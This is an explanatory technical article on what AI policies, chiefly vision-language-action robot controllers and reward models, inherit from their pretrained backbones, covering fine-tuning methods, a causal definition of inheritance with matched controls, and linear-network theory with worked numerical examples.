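# What AI policies inherit from the pretrained networks they are built on

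## What it means for a policy to inherit from a pretrained network

In machine learning, a policy is a model that maps what it observes, together with any instruction, to an action. The controller that turns a robot's camera images into arm movements is a policy. So is a language model, whose actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it emits in sequence. Developers seldom train a policy from scratch. They copy the weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes) of a network already trained on a large body of other data, usually text and images from the web, and continue training on the task they care about. Robotics has a particular need for this shortcut because its datasets have historically been several orders of magnitude smaller than the web data used to train language models (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*).

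It is less obvious what else a policy inherits with the copied weights. A robot may recognise a mug it has never handled because the pretrained network learned from many photographs of mugs. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that the web data used for pretraining also contains biases, misinformation and harmful content. Exposure to this content during pretraining does not show that it affects the robot's behaviour. To find out whether it does, researchers need a definition of inheritance that an experiment can test, which requires some idea of how people build these models.

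### From pretrained network to policy

The backbone is the network whose weights a developer copies. The initialisation of a training stage is the set of weights it starts with, which may be random or copied.

A robot controller's backbone is typically a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. An image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes these alongside the input text and produces an answer token by token. A robot policy built by training a VLM to output actions is called a vision-language-action model (VLA), a term introduced with Google's RT-2.

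In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the conversion minimal. They append one learnable token after the instruction and run the whole sequence through the VLM. A small new network, the action head, takes the last layer's output vector at that token and produces a chunk of several future movements. The head starts from random weights. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM from Alibaba, the copied part has 3,755 million weights and the head has 6.58 million, so about 99.8% of the policy's weights come from the VLM.

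Other designs add more or less to the pretrained network. According to *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), RT-2 and OpenVLA divide the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and assign each bin to a token in the existing vocabulary. The language model emits movements through the same output layer it uses for words. The robot models π0 and GR00T N1 instead attach a large separate module, called an action expert, that generates continuous movements.

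Training then proceeds on demonstrations, which are mostly recordings of a robot under human control. The usual objective, behaviour cloning, rewards the policy for giving high probability to what the demonstrator did:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $o_t$ the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_t$ the demonstrated action. The expression has no term for the web data or for anything the VLM could do before. Some developers continue with reinforcement learning, where the training signal comes from the robot's own attempts.

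A reward model makes a useful companion case. It does not act; it scores the responses of a policy, and the scores serve as that policy's training signal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. The developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that converts the final internal vector into a single number $r(x,y)$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The training data consist of pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one, $y_c$, to the other, $y_r$. The loss is

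$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. A model that scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1 assigns a probability of about 73% to the judge's choice, and training raises that probability.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a common pipeline in which the reward model and the policy trained on its scores both start from the same fine-tuned language model. Pretraining can therefore affect the finished chatbot in two ways, through the chatbot's initial weights and through the scores used to train it.

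### How much of the backbone may change

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained network further on new data. The developer decides how much this training can change the copied weights. Freezing the weights keeps them fixed while the new layers train. Full fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues use, lets every weight change.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between the two. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a correction of rank 32, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million, or about 3%.

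Developers can also keep training on web images and questions alongside the robot demonstrations. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) recommends this so that the model loses less of what it learned in pretraining. It also recommends blocking the gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight, from passing from the new action expert into the backbone. The action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients may be poor. *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes these gradients as unstable, because the backbone has to adapt to an action expert that is itself still changing. However, letting the gradients through can teach the backbone which details precise control requires, as *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) observes.

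### Inheritance as a comparison

Inheritance, in the sense used from here on, is a difference in the finished model's behaviour or internal representations that its pretrained initialisation causes. To detect it, researchers need a matched control: a second model that receives the same later training from a different initialisation. In symbols, let $T(\theta_0, D, s)$ be the model that results from starting weights $\theta_0$, later data $D$ and random seed $s$ (which fixes the order of the examples and any random starting values), and let $B$ be some measure of behaviour. The inherited part, relative to a control that starts from $\theta_0'$, is

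$$I = \mathbb{E}_s\big[B(T(\theta_0, D, s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[B(T(\theta_0', D, s))\big]$$

If $I$ is no larger than the variation between seeds, the experiment has found no inheritance. The new heads must also match across the policies being compared. To ensure this, *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) trains its backbone further on robot data, discards the heads used in that training, and attaches a fresh one before the comparison, so any gain must come from the backbone.

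What the experiment can show depends on the control. The obvious control is the same architecture started from random weights. On Calvin, a simulated tabletop benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' policy completed an average of 3.86 tasks in a sequence of five when it started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 1.38 when it started from random weights. This difference establishes that something useful carried over. But random weights are a poor control for subtler traits, because a robot that fails most of its tasks will differ from a competent one in almost every respect.

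Comparing two pretrained backbones avoids that problem. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data with identical LoRA settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Neither model is a neutral baseline, so the result measures only how the two differ from each other. Llama and Gemma also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the gap can be attributed only to the backbone as a whole.

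The cleanest control is a backbone that went through the same pretraining without the one thing under study. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) were able to use this control with image classifiers in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They pretrained one network on ordinary photographs and another on the same photographs with a yellow square added to some of the dogs, then fine-tuned both on data without the square. Nobody is likely to pretrain a large VLM twice for such a test, so most evidence about robots and chatbots relies on weaker controls.

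### Why the backbone itself is a poor yardstick

Without the control, comparing the finished model with its backbone does not reliably show which traits are inherited and which are new. A trait they share may be one that the later data would have taught any network, and a trait that appears only after fine-tuning may still depend on the pretrained weights.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give an example of the latter. They measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on a scale from −1 to 1. On one version of the test, the pretrained language models OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03. After each went through its own instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. From these scores alone, a reader would attribute the changes to the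 instruction data.

The researchers then trained each backbone on the other's instruction data as well as its own, with three random seeds per combination. Most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive, whichever data they were trained on. Across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same backbone resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The pretrained networks evidently differed in some way that the bias test could detect only after fine-tuning. The main experiment used only two backbones, so it is unclear how often this happens.

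The naive comparison has a more basic problem for robots. A VLM outputs text rather than actions, so it has no robot behaviour to compare with the finished policy's.

### Two things that look like inheritance

A finished model can pick up a bias from the later data alone. If the demonstrations always show the red block on the left, a policy may learn to reach left whatever its initialisation, and the control will do the same. Salman and colleagues rule this out with a three-part test: the bias must be present in the pretrained model, absent from a model trained from random weights on only the new data, and present in the fine-tuned model. In one of their examples, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, associate a chain-like pattern with the class for chain-link fences. After these networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset with no fences, laying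 the pattern over a test image still skewed their predictions. The pattern did not skew the predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through outputs, as when a developer trains a chatbot on text that a different model wrote. The chatbot then gets the trait from the data $D$, not from its starting weights $\theta_0$, even if sharing a starting point with the other model makes the transfer easier. Similarly, a reward model may have inherited leanings from its backbone, but the policy learns them from the reward model's scores.

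### Three fates of a pretrained feature

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activations that the input produces, and a feature is a property that one can recover from that pattern, such as the colour of an object. During fine-tuning, a policy can keep a pretrained feature and use it, keep it without using it, or lose it. To test whether the feature is still there, one can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover it from the activations. To test whether the policy uses it, one can change the feature in the input and check whether the output changes.

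A robot's knowledge of objects is the standard example of a pretrained feature that a policy keeps and uses. Kadam and Parsa summarise tests on the robot model π0.5 in which web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. The developers had mixed that web data into training, so the result concerns web knowledge in general and cannot isolate the contribution of the initial weights.

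A reward model built on a frozen backbone can ignore a feature that the backbone encodes. The score is $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the backbone's activation vector and $w$ the weights of the linear head. Suppose the backbone encodes the sharpness of a photograph along some direction $u$ in activation space. If $w \cdot u = 0$, a sharper picture gets the same score as a blurred one, but a probe would still find sharpness in $h$, and a new head could be trained to use it. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this architecture and finds that, with the same backbone, the choice of comparison pairs determines which reward the head learns.

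It is harder to show that a policy has lost a feature. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that π0 became worse at following language after robot training, and that blocking the action expert's gradients avoided the decline. Training may have overwritten the features π0 used to follow language, but π0 would behave the same way if those features were intact and it no longer used them. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test because it examined VLMs that could still answer in text. These models lost substantially more of their general abilities with full fine-tuning on questions about robot scenes than with LoRA.

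### What might be inherited

People use the word "inherit" for very different things. Developers use a pretrained backbone for its knowledge, such as what a mug looks like or what "left of" means. A spurious feature predicts the right answer in some training data without causing it, so it misleads elsewhere, as the chain pattern does. Social stereotypes tie a group of people to a trait or a role. Values appear as a ranking of ideals or outcomes, such as freedom above love. Dispositions are tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, such as a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

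A hidden objective, which is a stronger notion, is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour across situations and that the model does not disclose. Experimenters often study planted behaviours instead, which are responses to a particular trigger that someone deliberately trained into a model. Salman and colleagues' yellow square is a similar but simpler case.

Evidence about one item on this list is weak evidence about the others, because later training affects them so differently. Robot demonstrations require object knowledge at nearly every step, so training tends to preserve it. The demonstrations rarely include anything that would confirm or correct a view about freedom. A refusal is text, and a policy that outputs only arm movements cannot produce text. A robot could plausibly use its backbone's knowledge of knives without using whatever the backbone encodes about when handing someone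 a knife is dangerous.

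## Why starting weights still matter after further training

Even long fine-tuning can leave in place parts of the starting weights that the new task does not need, although the usual loss depends only on the new data. This is because gradient descent changes the weights only in ways that affect the loss on the new examples, and it can leave the rest as they were. The proof for a linear model is a few lines long, and theorists have since extended parts of the argument to networks with more than one layer.

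### Directions that the new data never touch

A linear model gives each input feature a weight, so its output on an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$. On a training example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ has the gradient

$$\nabla_w \ell_i = (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

The factor in brackets is a single number, the model's error on that example, so the gradient is a multiple of the training input. The logistic loss, which is common in classification, gives $(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i)\, x_i$ for labels 0 and 1, which is again a multiple of the input. After any number of steps, plain gradient descent has therefore changed the weights by some weighted sum of the training inputs. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums the span of the inputs. If a direction $v$ is at right angles to every training input, so that $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for all $i$,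 then

$$v \cdot w_{\text{final}} = v \cdot w_0$$

Salman and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a bias could outlast fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent doesn't change the model's weights along a direction orthogonal to every training input, so any bias the starting weights have along that direction remains. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions. It can also exist with a large dataset, if some feature never appears in it.

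Suppose a pretrained model has weights (0.2, 1.0) on two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the new task the label equals $x_1$, which is either 1 or −1. The feature $x_2$ was useful in pretraining but is irrelevant to the new labels, and it is always 0 in the new data. The gradient on the first weight is $w_1 - 1$, so training moves that weight from 0.2 to 1. The gradient on the second weight is always zero, so that weight stays at its pretrained value of 1.0. The trained model fits every new example perfectly.

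For the input (−1, 1.5), whose correct label is −1, this model outputs −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is wrong because it is positive. A matched control whose weights start at (0, 0) ends training at (1, 0) and correctly outputs −1. Both models have zero training loss, so a developer could not tell from the training record which of them relies on $x_2$.

For a linear model trained to convergence on squared loss, the inherited part of the output has an exact formula. Two models that start from $w_0$ and $w_0'$ and train on the same data differ, on an input $x$, by

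$$(w_0 - w_0') \cdot x_\perp$$

where $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ outside the span of the new data. In the example this is 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5, the gap between 0.5 and −1.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) derives a similar split for logistic regression and uses it to explain when pretraining can improve robustness. The final weights are the sum of two terms. One depends only on the new data, and the other is the part of the starting weights that lies outside that data's span. Pretraining can therefore make a model more robust only on inputs unlike anything in the new data, such as night scenes for a model fine-tuned on daytime ones. Spurious features survive fine-tuning in the same way as useful knowledge.

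That derivation assumes that the loss has a minimum. Logistic loss has none when a model can separate the training examples perfectly, as it can here, and it keeps falling as $w_1$ grows. With enough training, $w_1$ would pass 1.5 and the model would classify (−1, 1.5) correctly. The weight on $x_2$ would still be 1.0, so a large enough $x_2$ could mislead the model at any point in training.

### New data that contradict the old feature

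Now let $x_2$ be 1 or −1 at random in the new data, independently of the label. Averaged over the examples, the gradient on the second weight is $w_2$, so training shrinks that weight to zero. The model ends at (1, 0) from any starting point because the data now span both directions.

This works only if the weights on the two features can change separately. Suppose instead that the developer freezes the backbone, which computes the single feature $h = 0.2x_1 + 1.0x_2$, and trains only a multiplier $a$ on top of it. On the balanced data, the multiplier with the lowest squared error is

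$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h\,y]}{\mathbb{E}[h^2]} = \frac{0.2}{0.04 + 1} \approx 0.19$$

The effective weights are then about (0.04, 0.19), so $x_2$ still counts about five times as much as $x_1$. On the input (1, −1), the output is about −0.15, which has the wrong sign. The model gets the sign wrong whenever the two features disagree, which happens in half the examples. Its mean squared error is 0.96, barely better than the 1.0 it would get by always outputting zero. The developer has supplied the data needed to expose the spurious feature, but no adjustment to the head can correct for it.

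A real backbone supplies hundreds or thousands of features, so a head can often combine them to cancel an unwanted one, depending on how the backbone encodes them. Salman and colleagues found the same pattern as in the example when they tested image classifiers with a planted bias. Full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the bias, but training on balanced data with the backbone frozen did not.

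### Spurious features from both sources at once

New data often have spurious features of their own. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines two lemmas from earlier work to show that a fine-tuned model can rely on both a new spurious feature and one it inherited. If a spurious feature correlates with the label in the new data, training gives it a nonzero weight. If the backbone already relies on a different spurious feature that is absent from the new data, fine-tuning leaves the weight on that feature in place.

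We can see this in the running example if $x_2$ stays at 0 and we add a third feature $x_3$ that always equals $x_1$ in the new data but has no reliable connection to the label elsewhere. The weights start at (0.2, 1.0, 0). The first and third receive identical gradients, so each gains half of the missing 0.8, and training ends at (0.6, 1.0, 0.4).

For a test input with $x_1 = 1$, the output is 0.1 if $x_2$ is −0.5 and $x_3$ is 0, and 0.4 if $x_3$ is −0.5 and $x_2$ is 0. Both outputs have the right sign. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both −0.5, the output is −0.1, so the two features together cause an error that neither causes alone. A model trained from zero would end at (0.5, 0, 0.5) and output 0.25 on that last input.

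Roh and colleagues illustrate the point with a duck classifier. Most ducks in the fine-tuning photographs are white, so the classifier learns to use colour, while its backbone already relies on backgrounds such as ponds, where other animals also live. In their experiments on movie and product recommendation, they tested a fine-tuned language model under 20 kinds of data shift, and it did worse than both the original pretrained model and a model trained from random weights. The lemmas would predict this result, but the comparison does not show which features caused it. A backbone poorly suited to recommendation could also have contributed.

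### Where the argument stops being exact

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, including weights the data don't affect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step multiplies the untouched weight on $x_2$ by 0.999. After 1,000 steps 37% of it is left, and after 10,000 almost nothing. But developers usually fine-tune large models with far smaller learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the same decay strength removes only about 1% of the weight in 100,000 steps.

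Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. In the example, this doesn't affect the weight on $x_2$, because its gradient is exactly zero. But if every new input were a multiple of (1, 0.1), Adam would move both weights by roughly the same amount, whereas plain gradient descent would move them only along that line. Adam would therefore change the model in a direction the data do not span.

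Nonlinear layers are the most serious complication. In a network with output $f_\theta(x)$, the gradient of the squared loss on one example $x_i$ is the error times $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$, the sensitivity of the output to each weight. If these sensitivities hardly change during training, the network behaves like a linear model with one input dimension per weight. A network with billions of weights then has far more dimensions than training examples, and much of its initialisation can remain after training.

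Those dimensions are not recognisable features such as "yellow square", though, and two images with little in common may still share some of them, so training on one can change the response to the other. The span argument gives a reason to expect inheritance in large networks, but it doesn't show which traits will survive. Theorists have therefore studied models that have more than one layer but are still simple enough to solve.

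### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network gives each input feature its own chain of two weights, $u_d$ in the first layer and $v_d$ in the second, with no connections between chains:

$$f(x) = \sum_d u_d v_d\, x_d, \qquad \beta_d = u_d v_d$$

The effective weight on feature $d$ is $\beta_d$. The output is still linear in $x$, but the training is not. With very small steps, $\beta_d$ changes at the rate

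$$\dot{\beta}_d = -(u_d^2 + v_d^2)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_d}$$

so a feature whose two weights are already large learns faster than one whose weights are close to zero. Pretraining can now influence the result even in directions that the new data do span.

When many settings of the weights fit the new data, theorists describe gradient descent as reaching the one that minimizes an implicit penalty, a penalty that is not written into the loss. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights favours solutions that use few features and corresponds to what theorists call rich training. A penalty on the sum of squared weights spreads weight over many features and corresponds to lazy training, in which the network's internal features barely change.

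In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) work out the penalty when a developer pretrains such a network, resets the second layer to a new starting size and then fine-tunes it. They find four regimes. In the table, $\beta_d^{\text{pre}}$ is the effective weight after pretraining.

| Regime | Penalty on the new weights | Use of pretrained features | What leads there |
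|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\sum_d \lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | No preference for them; few features in total | First layer starts much smaller than the second; new second layer near zero |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | $\sum_d \beta_d^2 / \lvert\beta_d^{\text{pre}}\rvert$ | Reuse with little adaptation | Very small weights overall; first layer starts larger than the second |
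| Lazy, independent of pretraining | $\sum_d \beta_d^2$ | None | Very large weights overall, or a large new second layer |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between these limits | Reuse of a selected subset | Intermediate settings |

In the running example, suppose that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the new data, so that any two weights adding up to 1 fit perfectly. The unweighted sum of squares leads to (0.5, 0.5). If pretraining left effective weights of (0.2, 1.0), the weighted version leads to about (0.17, 0.83). Although the new data support both features equally, the model then relies mostly on the spurious one, $x_2$, because of its pretraining.

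Which regime applies depends heavily on the relative scale of the layers, $\lambda$. It runs from −1, when the second layer starts pretraining with much larger weights than the first, to 1, when the first layer's weights are much larger. In this model, $\lambda$ doesn't affect the function that pretraining learns, but it does affect how much of the learning remains in the first layer. This matters because the developer resets the second layer before fine-tuning. When the overall scale is very small and the new second layer starts at zero, the strength that feature $d$ carries into fine-tuning is proportional to $(1+\lambda)\,|\beta_d^{\text{pre}}|$. A network with $\lambda$ near −1 therefore carries over almost nothing, while one with $\lambda$ near 1 carries over a great deal and tends to reuse it unchanged.

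Anguita and colleagues also prove that no setting gives the full benefit of both reusing pretrained features and selecting only a few of them. They measure the preference for few features on a scale from 1 (strongest) to 2 (none), and dependence on pretraining from −1 (strongest) to 0 (none). The sum is always between 1 and 2, so the strongest dependence rules out any preference for few features. The rich, dependent regime has some of both, and it generalised best when the new task needed only some of the features learned in pretraining.

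The predictions were tested on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The network was pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, then fine-tuned on the remaining two, across fifty random splits. Starting the early layers with smaller weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as predicted, although the different scaling factors did not always rank in the expected order. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy.

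There is some mathematical reason to expect the theory to carry over. Training a ReLU network, whose units output zero when their input is negative, changes both the size and the direction of each unit's weights. The sizes follow the same equations as a diagonal network, but a diagonal network cannot represent changes in direction. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had earlier derived a penalty for ReLU networks that depends on how much the direction of each unit's weights changes, though only for training that explicitly penalises distance from the starting weights. They also found that rescaling the weights after pretraining improved ResNets but not Vision Transformers, the type of image network in many VLMs, which already relied on a small part of their pretrained representation.

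### A penalty that spares inherited features

Anguita and colleagues set the network's output to zero before fine-tuning. This erases an inherited weight of 1.0 on $x_2$ and keeps only the faster learning that comes with large first-layer weights. If $x_2$ is always 0 in the new data, the network never relearns that weight. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) instead starts from the pretrained function, and the result is quite different. This setup is closer to a chatbot that keeps its output layer through fine-tuning, while the reset is closer to a robot policy with a new action head.

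Let $S$ be the set of features to which pretraining gave a nonzero weight $\beta_i^0$. When the two layers start out nearly equal in size, the main part of the implicit penalty is

$$R(\beta) = \sum_{j \notin S} |\beta_j| \;+\; \sum_{i \in S} \big( |\beta_i| - \operatorname{sign}(\beta_i^0)\, \beta_i \big)$$

The penalty for a feature that pretraining did not use is $|\beta_j|$. For an inherited feature, the penalty is zero if the weight keeps its sign, however large it is, and $2|\beta_i|$ if the sign flips. A weight of 0.5 therefore adds a penalty of 0.5 on a new feature, 0 on an inherited feature whose sign is unchanged, and 1.0 on an inherited feature whose sign has flipped.

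In the running example with $x_2$ always 0, the solutions (1, 1.0) and (1, 0) both fit the data and have a penalty of zero. A smaller correction term determines which one training reaches. This term is lowest when an inherited weight keeps its old value, so the model ends at (1, 1.0), as the single-layer model did. When training starts from zero, a weight of 1.0 on $x_2$ would add 1 to the penalty, and training leaves the weight at 0.

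The penalty makes no distinction between inherited features that the new task needs and those that it does not. Whether the useless ones go away depends on the data. Suppose that $s$ of the $d$ features truly matter, that pretraining wrongly picked out $f$ others, and that $m$ of the relevant ones are missing or have the wrong sign. If the labels contain no noise, a number of examples of the order of

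$$s + f + m \log d$$

is enough, with high probability, for training to recover the correct weights exactly and to remove every wrongly inherited feature. Pretraining saves data because only the $m$ features still to be learned incur the factor $\log d$. Each wrongly inherited feature adds to the number of examples required.

With noisy labels, the developer has to stop training early to avoid fitting the noise. Declèves and colleagues prove that the model then finds all the relevant features and adds no new irrelevant ones, but it may keep features it wrongly inherited. They note that more data does not in general rule this out. The practical damage may be small, since their bound on the total error in the weights shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so with plenty of data any leftover feature must have a small weight.

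These guarantees assume that every feature varies independently in the new data, with a Gaussian distribution. They do not cover a feature that never appears or that always moves together with the correct one, and for such features the span argument and the penalties are less reassuring. The proofs also concern diagonal networks in the limit where the two layers match, and Declèves and colleagues do not extend them to networks that mix features.

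### How a new head distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also damage features that a developer would like to keep. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced one cause to the new head. They analysed the model $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where the pretrained matrix $B$ turns the input into features and $v$ is a head with random or zero starting weights. For one example, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the backbone is

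$$\nabla_B \ell = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, v\, x^\top$$

Because of the factor $v$, the early updates move the features in a direction set by the random head, which is unrelated to the task. The span argument applies again because of the factor $x^\top$, so $B$ changes for inputs like the new data but not for inputs orthogonal to that data. The head then adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

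A small variant of the running example shows this with numbers. Suppose both features are genuine, so the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and the backbone computes $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b = (1, 1)$. The correct head is then 1. The new data again have $x_2 = 0$. If the developer freezes the backbone, the head reaches 1 and the overall weights are (1, 1), which give the correct output for every input.

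If all the weights train together and the head starts at 0, the difference $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays constant, which determines where training ends. In this case, $b_1$ rises to 1.27, the head stops at 0.79, and $b_2$ stays at 1, so the overall weights are (1, 0.79). If the head starts at 2, the overall weights are (1, 1.82). The training error is zero in all of these cases, and the model is wrong only on inputs that involve $x_2$.

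Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with good pretrained features. Outside the span of the new data, the error of full fine-tuning stays above a fixed positive amount throughout training, so stopping early does not help. That amount grows with the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal one.

Their proposed remedy is to train the head first with the backbone frozen, and then train everything. In the small example, the head reaches 1 in the first stage, which brings the error to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. They prove that this method eliminates the error when the pretrained features are perfect, but they have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

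They then compared the methods on ten tests whose images differ from the fine-tuning images, such as photographs for a network fine-tuned on sketches. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Images like the fine-tuning data | Images from a different source |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Frozen backbone, new head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

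The advantage of freezing depended on the conditions assumed in the theory. With a weaker backbone, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar images, against 66% for freezing. Full fine-tuning also did better when the test images closely resembled the fine-tuning data.

The researchers also measured the distortion directly. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but in the linear theory features outside the span of the training data don't move at all, so the theory fits the real network only loosely. Training the head first cut both figures to around 0.001, which is stronger evidence that the head was driving the changes.

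Training the head first protects whatever the backbone encodes, including its faults. If the backbone feature is $0.2x_1 + 1.0x_2$ and the data are balanced, the first stage ends with a head multiplier of 0.19, and the model follows the spurious feature $x_2$. Only the later full training can remove $x_2$, so a developer who keeps that stage short to preserve good features will preserve $x_2$ too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in a two-layer linear model, the longer the head trains alone, the less the features move afterwards.

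### Distortion in nonlinear networks

Training the head first may not be enough when the new task needs a feature the backbone lacks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that already has $m$ of the $m+1$ features it needs. A head trained on only those $m$ features gives them the wrong weights to make up for the missing one. Once the network begins to learn the missing feature during full training, the head has to readjust, and the backbone changes along with it.

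In a simulation with 20 inherited features and 4,000 examples, training the head first only delayed the distortion, which eventually became comparable to that of full fine-tuning. Training the inner layer much more slowly than the head largely prevented the distortion, as did adding a penalty for moving the inner weights away from their pretrained values.

This partly conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' finding, on one image dataset, that training the head first beat both a higher learning rate for the head and explicit regularisation. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Their photographs showed animals and objects that a good image backbone already represents well, whereas Boursier and Flammarion deliberately withheld a feature. Robot control may be closer to the second case, since image and text pretraining teaches little about precise movement. Some robot developers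 go further and block all gradients from a new action head.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the method with a slow inner layer lets the network learn the missing feature while the inherited ones stay fixed. The number of examples required grows with the input dimension but not with $m$, while a network learning everything from scratch would need about $m$ times as many. The proof assumes one hidden layer, inherited features that are exactly right and at right angles to each other, and a head that adjusts infinitely faster than the layer below it. Their simulations relax some of these conditions and give similar results, but the networks are still tiny compared with a VLM.

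Evidence from larger networks suggests that distortion depends a good deal on the backbone. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a frozen backbone for networks pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Full fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by an average of 5.1 percentage points across all 24, but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25, by an average of 5.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it did not test training the head first, so other causes, such as overfitting to small datasets, remain possible.

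For language models, *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves error bounds for the standard setup, in which a pretrained backbone and a randomly initialized linear head train together. The bounds hold only for sufficiently wide networks. They limit the fine-tuned model's error on its new task but don't predict which pretrained features it will keep.

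## How a pretrained start changes training and which parts carry the benefit

A robot policy that starts from a VLM does far better than the same network started from random weights, but training usually has to change the pretrained weights before they are much use for control. The most systematic evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who turned nine open VLMs into policies using the minimal conversion described earlier, so differences between the policies come almost entirely from the backbones.

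### Pretrained and random starts

The nine models range from 1.7 to 31 billion weights. Six are from Alibaba's Qwen series, two are from Google's PaliGemma series, and the ninth is Microsoft's Kosmos-2, which specialises in locating objects in images. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each policy separately in three simulators. In Calvin, a policy trains on three tabletop scenes, then attempts 1,000 sequences of five tasks in a fourth scene with different colours. In SimplerEnv, it trains on BridgeV2, which contains recordings from a real robot arm, and attempts four simulated tasks 24 times each. In Libero-10, it attempts ten long tasks 50 times each.

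The policies see one small camera image and the instruction. They don't receive the arm's joint positions, because they might use those to predict movements without the image. The heads predict movements directly instead of generating them from random noise as π0 does, because π0's scores varied by up to 20 percentage points between repeated runs from the same starting scene. Every score comes from the best checkpoint of a training run, which inflates the scores of all the models.

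The researchers also trained three of the architectures from random weights. Calvin scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five.

| Backbone | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, random | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

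A larger network did little to compensate for the lack of pretraining. The 7-billion-weight model that started from random weights completed less than half as many tasks as the pretrained 3-billion-weight model.

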